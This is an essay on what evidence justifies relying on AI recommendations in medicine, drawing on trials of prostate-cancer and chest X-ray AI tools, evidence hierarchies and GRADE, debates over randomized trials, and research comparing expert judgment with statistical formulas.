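# Evidence standards for trusting AI judgments in high-stakes decisions

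## Evidence-based medicine and the question of relying on AI advice

Evidence standards are the rules by which a profession decides how much proof it needs before it acts on a claim. Medicine has unusually explicit standards, known as evidence-based medicine, which doctors and statisticians have developed since the early 1990s, mostly to judge treatments. Hospitals, courts and other institutions now face the related question of what evidence justifies deference to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, that is, acting on its recommendation without first confirming independently that it is right. Where mistakes come to light quickly, users can judge the system by recording how often it is right. That does not work when outcomes take years to appear or rarely appear at all, or when informed people disagree about what a good outcome would be.

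A man in his seventies with an intermediate-risk prostate tumour is about to have radiotherapy. He and his oncologist must decide whether to add a few months of androgen deprivation therapy, drugs that suppress male hormones. The drugs make the cancer less likely to spread, but they also cause hot flashes and loss of muscle and sexual function, and they may harm the heart. An AI system from Artera analyses his scanned biopsy slides and clinical data, and its report classifies him as someone who would gain little from the drugs. If he and his oncologist follow the report and the cancer is found elsewhere in his body nine years later, neither will know whether the drugs would have stopped it. If the cancer never spreads, they will not learn much either, since most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases.

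Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, followed 200 Australian men through this decision. Before and after seeing the AI report, each man and his clinician separately recorded their preferences, then made a joint choice. The joint choice changed in 55 cases, or 27.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21.4% to 34.2%. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a study's data leave statistically plausible, and it narrows as the number of cases grows. Of the 74 men who had first chosen the drugs, 52 dropped them, while only 3 of the other 126 took them up. Some men and clinicians also overruled the system. Of the 30 men it marked as likely to benefit, 17 went without the drugs, and 12 of those 17 had a predicted ten-year risk of spread below 3%.

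The Australian study has no cancer outcomes yet. It also has no separate comparator, usually current practice, against which to judge the AI-assisted decision, so nobody can say how many men would have changed their minds after a second long consultation without an AI report. Wegener and colleagues themselves point to the novelty of the trial setting, the 85% of reports that indicated little benefit, and their research partnership with the vendor.

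The AI report deserves to be taken seriously because of data from an older randomized trial. That trial assigned men by chance to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone drugs, so the groups differed at the start only by luck. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, ran the finished AI model on stored slides from 1,594 of those men, whose median follow-up was 14.9 years. Among the men the model marked as likely to benefit, the cancer had spread within 15 years in an estimated 4.0% of those who got the drugs and 14.4% of those who did not. Among the rest, the figures were 6.9% and 7.4%. This is strong evidence by the standards of medical AI. But no doctor in the trial saw the model's output, and the men had an older, lower-dose form of radiotherapy. The drugs may add less benefit at today's higher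 doses. Spratt and colleagues also did not find that the model separated the men by how much the drugs improved their overall survival.

### What evidence-based medicine asked of doctors

Doctors deferred to senior colleagues long before AI. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, 1992) describes a junior doctor whose patient, a healthy 43-year-old man, has just had his first seizure and asks whether he will have another. In "the way of the past," she asks her senior, who says the risk is high but cannot put a number on it. She tells the patient this, and he leaves vaguely frightened. In "the way of the future," she searches the medical literature by computer, which takes half an hour and costs $2.68. She finds a sound study, checks that it fits her patient, and can then tell him that his risk is 43% to 51% in the first year and probably under 20% once he has gone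 18 months without a seizure.

The group, chaired by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada, wanted doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from the biology of disease. One reason was that better evidence now existed. The randomized trial was an oddity in 1960, but by 1992 virtually no drug could enter practice without clinical trials. The other was that the older sources of confidence had a poor record, since treatments that should work on biological grounds may not. The group therefore placed much less value on authority and expected doctors to weigh the research themselves. It denied that this meant discarding clinical experience, and it conceded that many aspects of practice would never be adequately tested. It had no proof that patients of doctors trained this way did better, and it expected none because nobody was likely to run the long trial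 needed to show it. It therefore supported its own programme with weaker evidence and a plausible rationale, while warning that "compelling rationale has often proved misleading".

Critics replied that the movement would reduce medicine to following recipes. In *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996) answered with the definition that most doctors still learn: the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. The definition includes clinical expertise and the patient's own choice. Doctors need expertise to decide whether the research applies to a particular patient at all. The paper also argued that the right kind of study depends on the question. To learn whether a test is accurate, researchers should try it on people suspected of having the disease rather than run a randomized trial. To learn whether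 a treatment works, they should randomize if they can, because other designs "routinely lead to false positive conclusions about efficacy". Sackett and colleagues made exceptions for treatments that save people from otherwise certain death and for decisions that cannot wait for a trial.

According to the 1996 article, a general physician who wanted to keep up with the literature would have had to read 19 articles a day, every day of the year, but British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. So although the movement told doctors to check the evidence for themselves, most had to rely on someone else to sort it.

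### Ranking studies and rating certainty

An evidence hierarchy does some of that sorting. It ranks study designs by how well they are thought to guard against systematic error. Many exist, and Blunt, in *Hierarchies of Evidence*, keeps a database of them. One of the best known comes from Oxford, where Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, gave a separate ranking for each of seven clinical questions. Two of the seven matter most for AI advice:

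| Level | Is this test accurate? | Does this intervention help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of studies that test patients against a consistent reference standard, with blinding | Systematic review of randomized trials |
| 2 | A single study of that kind | A single randomized trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Studies with non-consecutive patients or an inconsistent reference standard | Non-randomized study that follows treated and untreated groups |
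| 4 | Case-control study, or a poor or non-independent reference standard | Case series, case-control study, or comparison with past patients |
| 5 | Reasoning from mechanism | Reasoning from mechanism |

A systematic review gathers and appraises all the studies on a question. The reference standard is the answer researchers use to judge whether a result is right or wrong, such as a biopsy result. An AI system produces answers like a test and changes care like a treatment, so it needs evidence for both roles, and good evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

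The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine presents its levels of evidence as a short-cut for busy people. A doctor with only a few minutes can use them to decide which evidence to look at first. The levels do not establish how good that evidence is, and they are not a recommendation, because the patient may differ from the people in the studies or may not want what the treatment offers. Philosophers of medicine dispute whether the ranking is sound even as a short-cut.

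Guideline panels mostly need finer distinctions, and many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel using GRADE rates a whole body of evidence, one outcome at a time, as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. The initial rating depends on study design. In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), randomized trials start at high and non-randomized studies of interventions start at low, because people who receive a treatment tend to differ from people who do not in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. A study with no comparison group almost always drops to very low.

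The panel then adjusts the rating, and can lower it for five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, a mismatch between the studies and the question, too few data, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. As an example of the last problem, Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

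Ratings for non-randomized studies can also go up. If a sound body of such studies shows that a risk more than doubled or more than halved, the panel considers raising the rating one level, or two levels for a fivefold change, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects that large. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about four and a half times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who sleep on their backs, which is enough to raise the rating one level. A gradient, in which more exposure goes with more effect, can also raise the rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

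*The Role of Human Epididymis Protein 4 in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Diseases*, a review of a blood marker, explains that studies of a test's accuracy have their own starting point in GRADE, which is high. A panel could therefore properly report high certainty that an AI system is accurate and very low certainty that it benefits patients.

### Accuracy, changed decisions and changed outcomes

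People who recommend an AI system often conflate three claims: that its output is accurate, that the output changes what people decide, and that the changed decisions improve the outcome they are meant to serve, such as survival. Radiologists had earlier faced the same confusion about scanners. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) sorted the evidence for an imaging test into six levels: the technical quality of the image, diagnostic accuracy, the effect on the doctor's diagnostic thinking, the effect on the plan for managing the patient, the patient's outcome, and the costs and benefits for society. The paper argued that success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it.

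In the prostate case, Spratt and colleagues provide evidence about accuracy, and somewhat more than that because their data came from a randomized trial of the drugs. Wegener and colleagues provide evidence about changed decisions. Nobody yet has data on changed outcomes. The FDA's authorization also concerns accuracy. It covers software that forecasts long-term outcomes, according to Imaging Technology News' *AI-Digital Pathology Software for Prostate Cancer Care* (2025).

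General practitioners in England send about 2.2 million people a year for chest X-rays, and some of them have lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a large British trial of software that flags suspicious X-rays so that radiologists can read them first. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* notes that earlier tests had found the tool highly accurate. Of the 558 people in the trial who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, the software had marked the X-rays of 503 as abnormal in some way, compared with 472 for the radiologists. The software also raised many false alarms.

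The researchers randomized days rather than patients, prioritizing flagged X-rays on some days and not on others. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays. Prioritization cut the median wait for a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days in both groups. Diagnosis took 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, and the cancers were no less advanced when doctors found them. Woznitza and colleagues think the reports probably still came too late to change what happened next, perhaps because the hospitals lacked the capacity to read X-rays at once and arrange the follow-up tests. In a smaller study by some of the same researchers, staff read the X-ray at once and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

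The AI output was available on all days, so the trial tested the effect of reordering the queue, not whether radiologists do better with the software than without it. The trial also did not measure survival, for which time to diagnosis is only a stand-in.

Studies of simpler software have measured deaths. Hospital computers can alert doctors when a patient's blood tests meet the standard definition of acute kidney injury. These alerts use a fixed rule, not AI, and their accuracy is hardly in question because the rule is more or less the definition. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies, 6 of them randomized. With alerts, patients were 45% more likely to see a kidney specialist and 16% more likely to have dialysis. Mortality was 15.7% with alerts and 16.7% without, a relative risk of 0.96 with a confidence interval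 of 0.89 to 1.03. The data are compatible with anything from an 11% fall in deaths to a 3% rise, and Chen and colleagues rated the certainty of this result as low under GRADE.

Accuracy is sometimes enough to base a decision on. *Guidelines for guideline developers* points out that direct evidence of how a test affects patients often does not exist. Panels still have to decide without it. According to *Methodological challenges in appraising evidence on diagnostic testing for WHO guidelines*, a World Health Organization panel on hepatitis B and C accepted accuracy as a reasonable substitute for patient outcomes because testing does little direct harm, effective and acceptable treatments exist, and people who test positive can get them. The chest X-ray software may have fallen short on something like the last condition.

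### Slow, rare and contested outcomes

Some outcomes, such as the spread of prostate cancer, appear only months or years after the decision. This delay is an obstacle for randomized trials that wait for the final outcome. If a trial of the Artera system followed men for 15 years, clinics would probably have replaced the software and radiotherapy it tested by the time it reported results. Researchers get around this by using surrogate measures, which they can collect sooner, or by running a new model on the records of an old trial, as Spratt and colleagues did.

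Ordinary studies see few or no cases of a rare outcome. Colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 0.85 of every 1,000 people, so a trial with 1,000 people in each group would expect about one perforation among those who had the procedure. The figure comes from hospital records on more than 97,000 people. Guyatt and colleagues count it as high-certainty evidence even without a control group, because the bowel almost never perforates on its own within the same 30 days. Errors that follow AI advice can seldom be assessed without a comparison. Doctors miss cancers without AI too, so a count of missed cancers means little unless it is compared with the count under current practice. Even the chest X-ray trial had too few cancers to estimate the effect on time to diagnosis precisely. With 558 cancers, the range ran from 17% faster to 16% slower, compared with 7% faster to 2% slower for time to CT,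 which was based on 13,347 scans.

An outcome is contested when informed people disagree about the right answer or about what would count as a good result. Before they saw any AI report, the clinicians in the Australian study favoured hormone drugs for 46% of the men, while the men themselves favoured them in 30% of cases, even though both groups had just discussed the same tumours and risks. A randomized trial could measure how often the drugs prevent spread, but not how many months of side effects that is worth. Someone would also have to choose which result counted as success before the trial began.

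Disagreement about the right answer is a particular problem for accuracy studies, because they need a reference standard. In the British trial, the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 30% of X-rays. Expert reviewers examined most of the disputed X-rays, and the researchers treated the reviewers' reading as correct when calculating the software's accuracy.

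## The argument over ranking randomized trials first

The Oxford levels and GRADE both initially rank randomized trials above other studies for judging whether an intervention helps, so anyone who wants to rely on AI advice without a trial should know what a trial would have added. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about this ranking for decades. The critics are right about several things, but few of their valid points are reasons to prefer weaker designs for the kind of effect that AI advice usually has.

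### How chance assignment works

Suppose a drug does nothing. Half of the patients who might take it are fit, and 10% of them will die within a year. The other half are frail, and 30% of them will die. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the fit patients and 20% of the frail ones. Then 14% of those who took the drug die, compared with 26% of those who did not, and a useless drug appears to cut deaths nearly in half. The difference disappears if researchers compare fit patients with fit and frail with frail, but they can do this only if they thought to record frailty.

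The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright write the problem as an equation. For each patient *i*, according to Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*,

Yᵢ = βᵢTᵢ + γ₁xᵢ₁ + γ₂xᵢ₂ + …

Y is the outcome. T is 1 if the patient gets the treatment and 0 if not, and β is how much the treatment changes that patient's outcome. Each x is some other cause, such as frailty, with its own weight γ. Nobody can observe β for a single patient, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. But if researchers subtract the average outcome of the untreated group from the average outcome of the treated group, they get

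(average β among the treated) + (S₁ − S₀)

where S₁ and S₀ are the average combined contributions of all the other causes in the treated and untreated groups. In the example, the average β is zero and the whole 12-point difference comes from S₁ − S₀.

A coin toss sets T independently of frailty and everything else about the patient, including things nobody has thought to measure. S₁ − S₀ will still differ from zero in any one trial, but it averages zero over all the ways the coins could have fallen. The researchers can therefore get an estimate that is right on average without a list of the other causes or a theory of how the drug works. They can also calculate how far apart chance alone would typically push the groups, which gives them the confidence interval.

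If the two groups in a trial were identical in every other cause of the outcome, and stayed identical, a better average result among the treated would prove that the treatment helped at least some of them. Real trials fall short of this ideal, partly because of what happens after randomization. People refuse their assigned treatment, doctors care for the two groups differently, or the staff who judge the outcomes know who got what. Deaton and Cartwright cite an analysis of a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, which found that side effects revealed the assignments of nearly half the women on hormones but only a few of those on placebo. Trials of AI advice always have a version of this problem, because nobody can hide the advice from the clinician who has to act on it.

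### Whether one randomization is enough

Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, pointed out that randomization does not literally control for every other factor, known and unknown, though people often say it does. If researchers draw lots to split ten fit and ten frail patients into two groups of ten, about 18 times in 100 one group gets seven or more of the frail patients. With 200 patients, a split that lopsided practically never happens, but frailty is only one factor, and Worrall's stronger point is that there are indefinitely many. If each of 100 unrelated factors has a 5% chance of a bad imbalance, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Researchers run a given trial once, so it helps little that the imbalances would cancel out over endless repetitions.

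Senn (2011) argues convincingly in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials* that valid inference does not require balanced groups. He uses a game in which a statistician must give the odds that two dice will total ten. The chance is 1 in 12 before either die has landed, and it is still 1 in 12 if the first has landed but nobody has looked at it. If the statistician has seen a four, the chance is 1 in 6, and if he has seen a three, it is zero. Unmeasured differences between the groups are like the unseen die, and the confidence interval already allows for them. Measured differences are like the die he has seen, and it is a mistake to ignore them because the trial was randomized. Only the total, S₁ − S₀, matters, and many small imbalances tend to offset one another.

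Worrall's objection therefore refutes a slogan but not most of the method. The objection is stronger when a few people respond enormously and most hardly respond, as can happen with healthcare spending. Cartwright, in *What evidence should guidelines take note of?*, describes simulated trials of this kind in which the true average effect was zero. Significant effects appeared too often, even in quite large trials, because the result depended on which group the extreme cases landed in.

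Worrall did accept one argument for randomizing, which he called "cast-iron". If doctors choose who gets a new treatment, they may steer it towards patients they expect to do well, perhaps without noticing. Randomization prevents this, although he thought any other method that kept doctors' opinions out of the allocation would work as well. He quotes the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto, who thought such selection could easily produce a twofold difference in outcomes where none existed, but could not plausibly produce a tenfold one. Most of the important advances in treatment are moderate, so a twofold error is enough to hide a real advance or make a useless treatment look like one.

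Worrall also thinks the preference for randomized trials has done harm, and his main example concerns newborn babies. In the late 1970s doctors in Michigan began treating a deadly lung condition with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Historically more than 80% of babies with the condition had died, but fewer than 20% died with ECMO. The doctors were already confident in ECMO, but they expected colleagues to dismiss anything short of a randomized trial, so they ran one in which babies were more likely to be assigned to whichever treatment was succeeding. One baby received conventional treatment and died, and 11 received ECMO and lived. Critics were unconvinced because only one baby had received conventional treatment. Deaton and Cartwright report that in a further trial four of ten babies died on conventional treatment and none of nine died on ECMO.

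Anyone who thinks the historical comparison was already good evidence will find those deaths hard to justify. The doctors were right that ECMO saved lives. But in the last trial, 40% of the babies on conventional treatment died, half the historical rate. There were only ten babies in that group, but the gap suggests that the historical comparison exaggerated the benefit, either because ordinary care had improved or because the babies in the trial were less ill.

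### From the trial to another hospital

Even a perfect trial shows only that a treatment worked, on average, among the people who took part. Someone deciding whether to use it elsewhere needs to know that it will work there, and Cartwright has long argued that trials cannot show this. The size of the effect depends on what she calls support factors, the other things that must be in place for the treatment to work. For example, many countries pay poor families to send their children to school and to clinics. These payments have often worked because parents want the money and do not much object to schooling or vaccination, and because there are staffed schools and clinics nearby. The same payments would not get children vaccinated in a place with no clinic.

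Users can in principle adjust a trial's result to fit their own setting. Suppose an alert saves 10 in every 100 patients on wards with a specialist on call and none on wards without one. It will save 8 in 100 in a trial where 80% of patients are on wards with a specialist, but 2 in 100 in a hospital where only 20% are. To make the adjustment, though, someone has to know that the specialist matters, and randomized trials are attractive because researchers can run them without knowing such things.

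More trials do not necessarily help. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that learns from repeated experience to expect food from the farmer each morning, until he wrings its neck on Christmas morning. Deaton and Cartwright remark that a randomized trial would have led the chicken to the same conclusion. The chicken needed to understand why the farmer fed it. The benefit of AI advice also depends heavily on support factors, such as the capacity for prompt follow-up tests, which the hospitals in the chest X-ray trial may have lacked.

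The objection gives no reason to rank another design above the trial, because the results of observational studies also transfer poorly to other populations, as Deaton and Cartwright accept. But it does weaken the case for ranking a trial above a study of the population that the decision concerns. Cartwright describes several ways to study that population without randomizing. For example, patients who live near one hospital may get surgical treatment A, and those who live further away may get treatment B. If distance affects recovery only through the choice of treatment, comparing the two groups shows which treatment works better for these patients. That is a large assumption, since distant patients may also be poorer or arrive later.

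### Types of study and particular studies

Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, wants medicine to abandon evidence hierarchies. He first objects that a hierarchy ranks types of study, while doctors and patients have to rely on particular studies, some of which are very poor. He cites the RECORD trial, which GlaxoSmithKline ran after smaller trials had suggested that its diabetes drug rosiglitazone damaged the heart. The main outcome counted all cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, very likely including many unrelated to the drug, which made any harm harder to detect. The participants were also unusually healthy, with a heart attack rate about 40% of that of comparable people outside the trial. RECORD may have been an extreme case, but sloppiness is common. In 85% of 107 trials of a single intervention, reviewers could not tell whether the staff enrolling patients could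 have known the next assignment in advance. Staff who know it can steer patients into a particular group, which defeats the purpose of randomizing. By contrast, the first evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from large studies without randomization.

He also argues that one ranking cannot serve every question. Researchers usually choose participants and outcomes that make a benefit easy to detect, but the same choices make harms harder to detect. A ranking that suits the question of whether a drug works may therefore be wrong for the question of whether it is dangerous.

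GRADE lets a panel mark a bad trial down and a strong observational study up, which seems to answer the complaint about poor trials. Stegenga replies that such adjustments abandon the hierarchy. Once several features of a study determine its rating, he sees no good reason for randomization to set the starting point while the other features move the rating by a level or two. Existing checklists and scoring tools judge a study on as many as 35 features and can weight each as it deserves. He considers them better than hierarchies, though he admits they have problems too.

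The fullest defence comes from Jeremy Howick, the lead author of the 2011 Oxford levels. Howick (2011), in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine*, starts with a problem for his own side. Many of the treatments that doctors trust most, including the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking and defibrillation for stopped hearts, have never been tested in a randomized trial. Howick would replace the strict ranking with a test. A comparative study counts as good evidence if the effect it shows is larger than the combined effect of all the plausible confounders, meaning other differences between the groups that could have produced the result. In the example of the useless drug, frailty alone nearly halved the deaths, so an observational study reporting that deaths had halved would fail the test. One reporting a tenfold fall would probably pass. A well-run trial can pass with a much smaller effect because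 it has fewer plausible confounders.

Howick's test answers most of Worrall's case. It credits randomization mainly with removing selection bias, which Worrall concedes, and it lets a careful non-randomized study count. It also answers Stegenga's point about particular studies, since users apply it to each study individually. Stegenga considers this another abandonment of the hierarchy, but that seems to be largely a dispute about a word, because Howick himself says that strict hierarchies should go. Stegenga has a stronger objection that Howick does not say how to weigh different kinds of good evidence against each other. The test also does not answer Cartwright's objection, because an effect can be much larger than that of any confounder in one hospital and be absent in the next.

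### How often trials and other studies disagree

The argument over ranking trials first would matter much less if non-randomized studies usually gave the same answers. Comparisons from the 1970s and 1980s suggested that they did not, and that studies using past patients as the comparison group exaggerated benefits. Newer comparisons have found closer agreement. Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews, published the broadest in 2024, *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness derived from randomised controlled trials*, by Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues. They pooled 34 reviews that had compared trials with observational studies of the same questions. They divided the effect in the trials by the effect in the observational studies, so that 1 would mean perfect agreement, and got 1.08, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.15. In 23 of the 34 reviews,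 the two kinds of study agreed on average. Toews and colleagues rated the certainty of these findings as low, mainly because many of the reviews had weaknesses.

In *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined 346 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several studies) on individual questions about drugs. Each had combined randomized and non-randomized results, and the researchers separated them. On average, the two sets of results did not clearly differ. The ratio between them was 0.95, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.02. But in 130 of the 346 meta-analyses (37.6%), the randomized trials alone supported a different statistical conclusion about the drug than the non-randomized studies alone.

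The average hides the disagreement because the differences run in both directions. In 65 cases the non-randomized studies made the drug look at least twice as good as the trials did, and in 56 cases the reverse was true. Suppose observational studies find that one drug halves the odds of death while trials find no change, and that for a second drug the trials find the halving and the observational studies find no change. The ratios between the two kinds of study are one half and two, which average to exactly 1 on the logarithmic scale researchers use for ratios. Yet if the trials were right, anyone who relied on the observational studies would have been badly wrong about both drugs.

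The figure of 37.6% overstates the problem. In most of these cases one set of studies showed an effect and the other was inconclusive, which can happen because one set was smaller. The two sets showed clear effects in opposite directions in only four cases. They differed by more than chance would usually explain in 54 cases, or 15.6%, but about 17 such cases would be expected even if the two designs never really differed. Trials also disagree with one another. Worrall cites a 1997 study in which meta-analyses failed to predict the results of later large trials 35% of the time. He also objects to assuming the trial is right whenever the two designs differ, and these comparisons cannot show which was right.

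One result does support the argument about selection. Some of the non-randomized studies were experiments in which the investigators had some control over who got the drug but did not assign it at random. Randomized trials found effects 19% smaller, on average, than these experiments did. The exaggeration was clearest where people with a stake in the treatment could influence who received it.

In nutrition research, randomized trials and cohort studies can agree on average even when individual pairs of studies differ widely. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched individual trials with studies that had followed people on different diets. Across 54 pairs, the average ratio between the two results was 1.00, which means perfect agreement on average, but they expected the ratio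 for the next pair to fall anywhere from 0.64 to 1.56. If a cohort study reports that a diet cuts the risk of a disease by 20%, a trial of the same diet could plausibly show anything from a cut of about half to an increase of about a quarter.

A hospital choosing an AI system has perhaps one or two studies of it and cannot tell in advance which way their results err. Even for an institution that makes hundreds of such choices, averaging out the errors helps little, because adopting a useless system does not make up for rejecting a useful one, and the two mistakes harm different patients.

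### When a trial is unnecessary

The best-known argument against insisting on randomized trials is satirical. In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched the medical literature for randomized trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that everyone might benefit if the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine organized and took part in such a trial.

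Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues ran a randomized trial of parachutes, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. The 23 who took part jumped from parked aircraft, at an average height of 0.6 metres. All survived unhurt, so the parachutes made no difference. The serious point is that when people already believe in a treatment, those who need it most may stay out of the trial, and an effective treatment can then appear useless.

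The researchers planning the spoof trial assumed that 99% of people jumping from 4,000 metres without a parachute would die or be seriously injured, and that parachutes would prevent 95% of these outcomes. On those assumptions, a trial with only 14 participants would have a 99% chance of detecting the effect. When an effect is that large, ordinary experience provides enough cases to show it without a trial.

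Parachutes need no trial because nearly everyone knows what happens to people who fall without a parachute, the result follows within minutes, the mechanism is plain, and no other difference between people who do and do not wear them could explain the gap in survival. Some medical treatments come close. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug that made all detectable signs of cancer disappear in each of the first 12 patients treated for one genetic type of rectal tumour. Such tumours hardly ever vanish untreated, so a dozen patients can show that the drug works on the tumour. It takes longer to learn whether these patients will live as long as they would have after standard treatment. Similarly, the evidence that defibrillators stop lethal heart rhythms is so strong that, according to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based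 medicine*, a large enough trial that failed to find fewer deaths from such rhythms would be wrong. But the paper makes this claim only for deaths from abnormal rhythms, and total deaths might not fall.

AI advice seldom meets these conditions. Its effect is usually modest, because the comparator is a trained professional who would often have made the same decision. Suppose that an impressive system changes one decision in four and that each change halves a 10% risk of a bad outcome. The overall risk would fall only from 10% to 8.75%. Even if each change removed the risk entirely, the overall risk would be 7.5%, unless the system changed the decisions for the patients at highest risk. Both improvements are far smaller than the twofold difference that selection alone can create. Selection could easily distort comparisons between hospitals, because those that adopt AI early may also have more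 staff and newer equipment.

The other conditions are no easier to meet, since many of the outcomes are slow or contested and the mechanism is harder to follow. Even when engineers understand how a model reaches its output, the benefit depends on whether staff believe the advice and have the time and equipment to act on it. The most likely exceptions are places where no expert is available, such as a clinic with an X-ray machine and nobody trained to read the images. The effect there could be large and quick enough to see without a trial, if the clinic can treat what the software finds.

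## Expert judgment, statistical prediction and when to defer

Most hospitals have someone who can read an X-ray. Relying on an AI system there means setting aside a trained person's judgment, so whether to do so depends partly on how good that judgment is. Since the 1920s, researchers have studied this by comparing the predictions of experts and simple formulas on the same cases. The formulas have done remarkably well, though such comparisons are possible only where the outcomes eventually become known.

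### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 offenders released on parole. Burgess took 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They did slightly better than the tally at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, know of no earlier comparison of the two methods.

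In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used two numbers, the student's school record and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both numbers, several other test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. Despite this extra information, they predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did and men's grades less well.

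A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia used a scale that combined 30 ratings of each patient. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the right category of outcome about 81% of the time, while the hospital's psychiatrists did so about 45% of the time. Many of the ratings were themselves psychiatric impressions, including some highly speculative judgments of character, so psychiatrists were apparently noticing useful things but combining them badly.

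The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). After a later correction to one of them, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in every study. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the much larger literature that followed and found that formulas and other fixed rules were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Its 136 studies covered medicine, psychology, education and crime. In an earlier count of the same studies by Grove and Meehl, the fixed rule was clearly better in 64, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant one about as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

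The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and more experienced experts did little better than novices. In most of the studies the experts also had information that the formula lacked, and the reverse was never true. Since nearly half of the studies ended in a tie, the safest reading is that formulas rarely do worse than experts. Grove and Meehl thought ties should count in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper, but that depends on the price. One commercial service they mention charged about $30, roughly an hour's pay at the time, to interpret a personality test that most clinicians could interpret in 10 to 40 minutes.

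Clinicians have often objected that a formula developed elsewhere may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl answer that clinicians also trained elsewhere, and that a clinic can check by tallying the hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This is good advice when outcomes are known within a year or two, but for the prostate decision it would take well over a decade. Their confidence that formulas transfer well also rests on simple sums of a few factors, which work tolerably even with badly chosen weights. That doesn't justify assuming that a model that reads scans will transfer well.

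Another objection is that clinicians want to change what happens to a patient, while a formula only predicts it. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will do some good. They are right, but that prediction is about how much difference the treatment will make. A formula could predict very accurately which men's cancers will spread without showing which of those men the hormone drugs would help.

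### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for cases in which an expert should overrule a formula. In his best-known example, recounted in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula predicts that a man will go to the movies, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account. The clinician can confidently reject the prediction because anyone can verify a broken leg, and it makes it very unlikely that the man will go out.

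Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely, if ever, have facts as good as this. Other doctors probably have them more often. For example, a doctor may know of an allergy that is missing from the record an AI system used to recommend a drug, or know that the scan it analysed was taken before the tumour was removed. But an expert who is free to overrule the system will also do so for weaker reasons, such as a patient who seems anxious or a memory of a similar case that went badly. Bishop and Trout, two philosophers impressed by the evidence for formulas, think experts making high-stakes judgments should sometimes use "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept its answer.

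### When experience teaches

Some experts nevertheless make excellent judgments very quickly. The psychologist Gary Klein had found this among firefighters and nurses, while Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of confident professionals. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that signs the expert can notice reliably predict what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that how confident an expert feels is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

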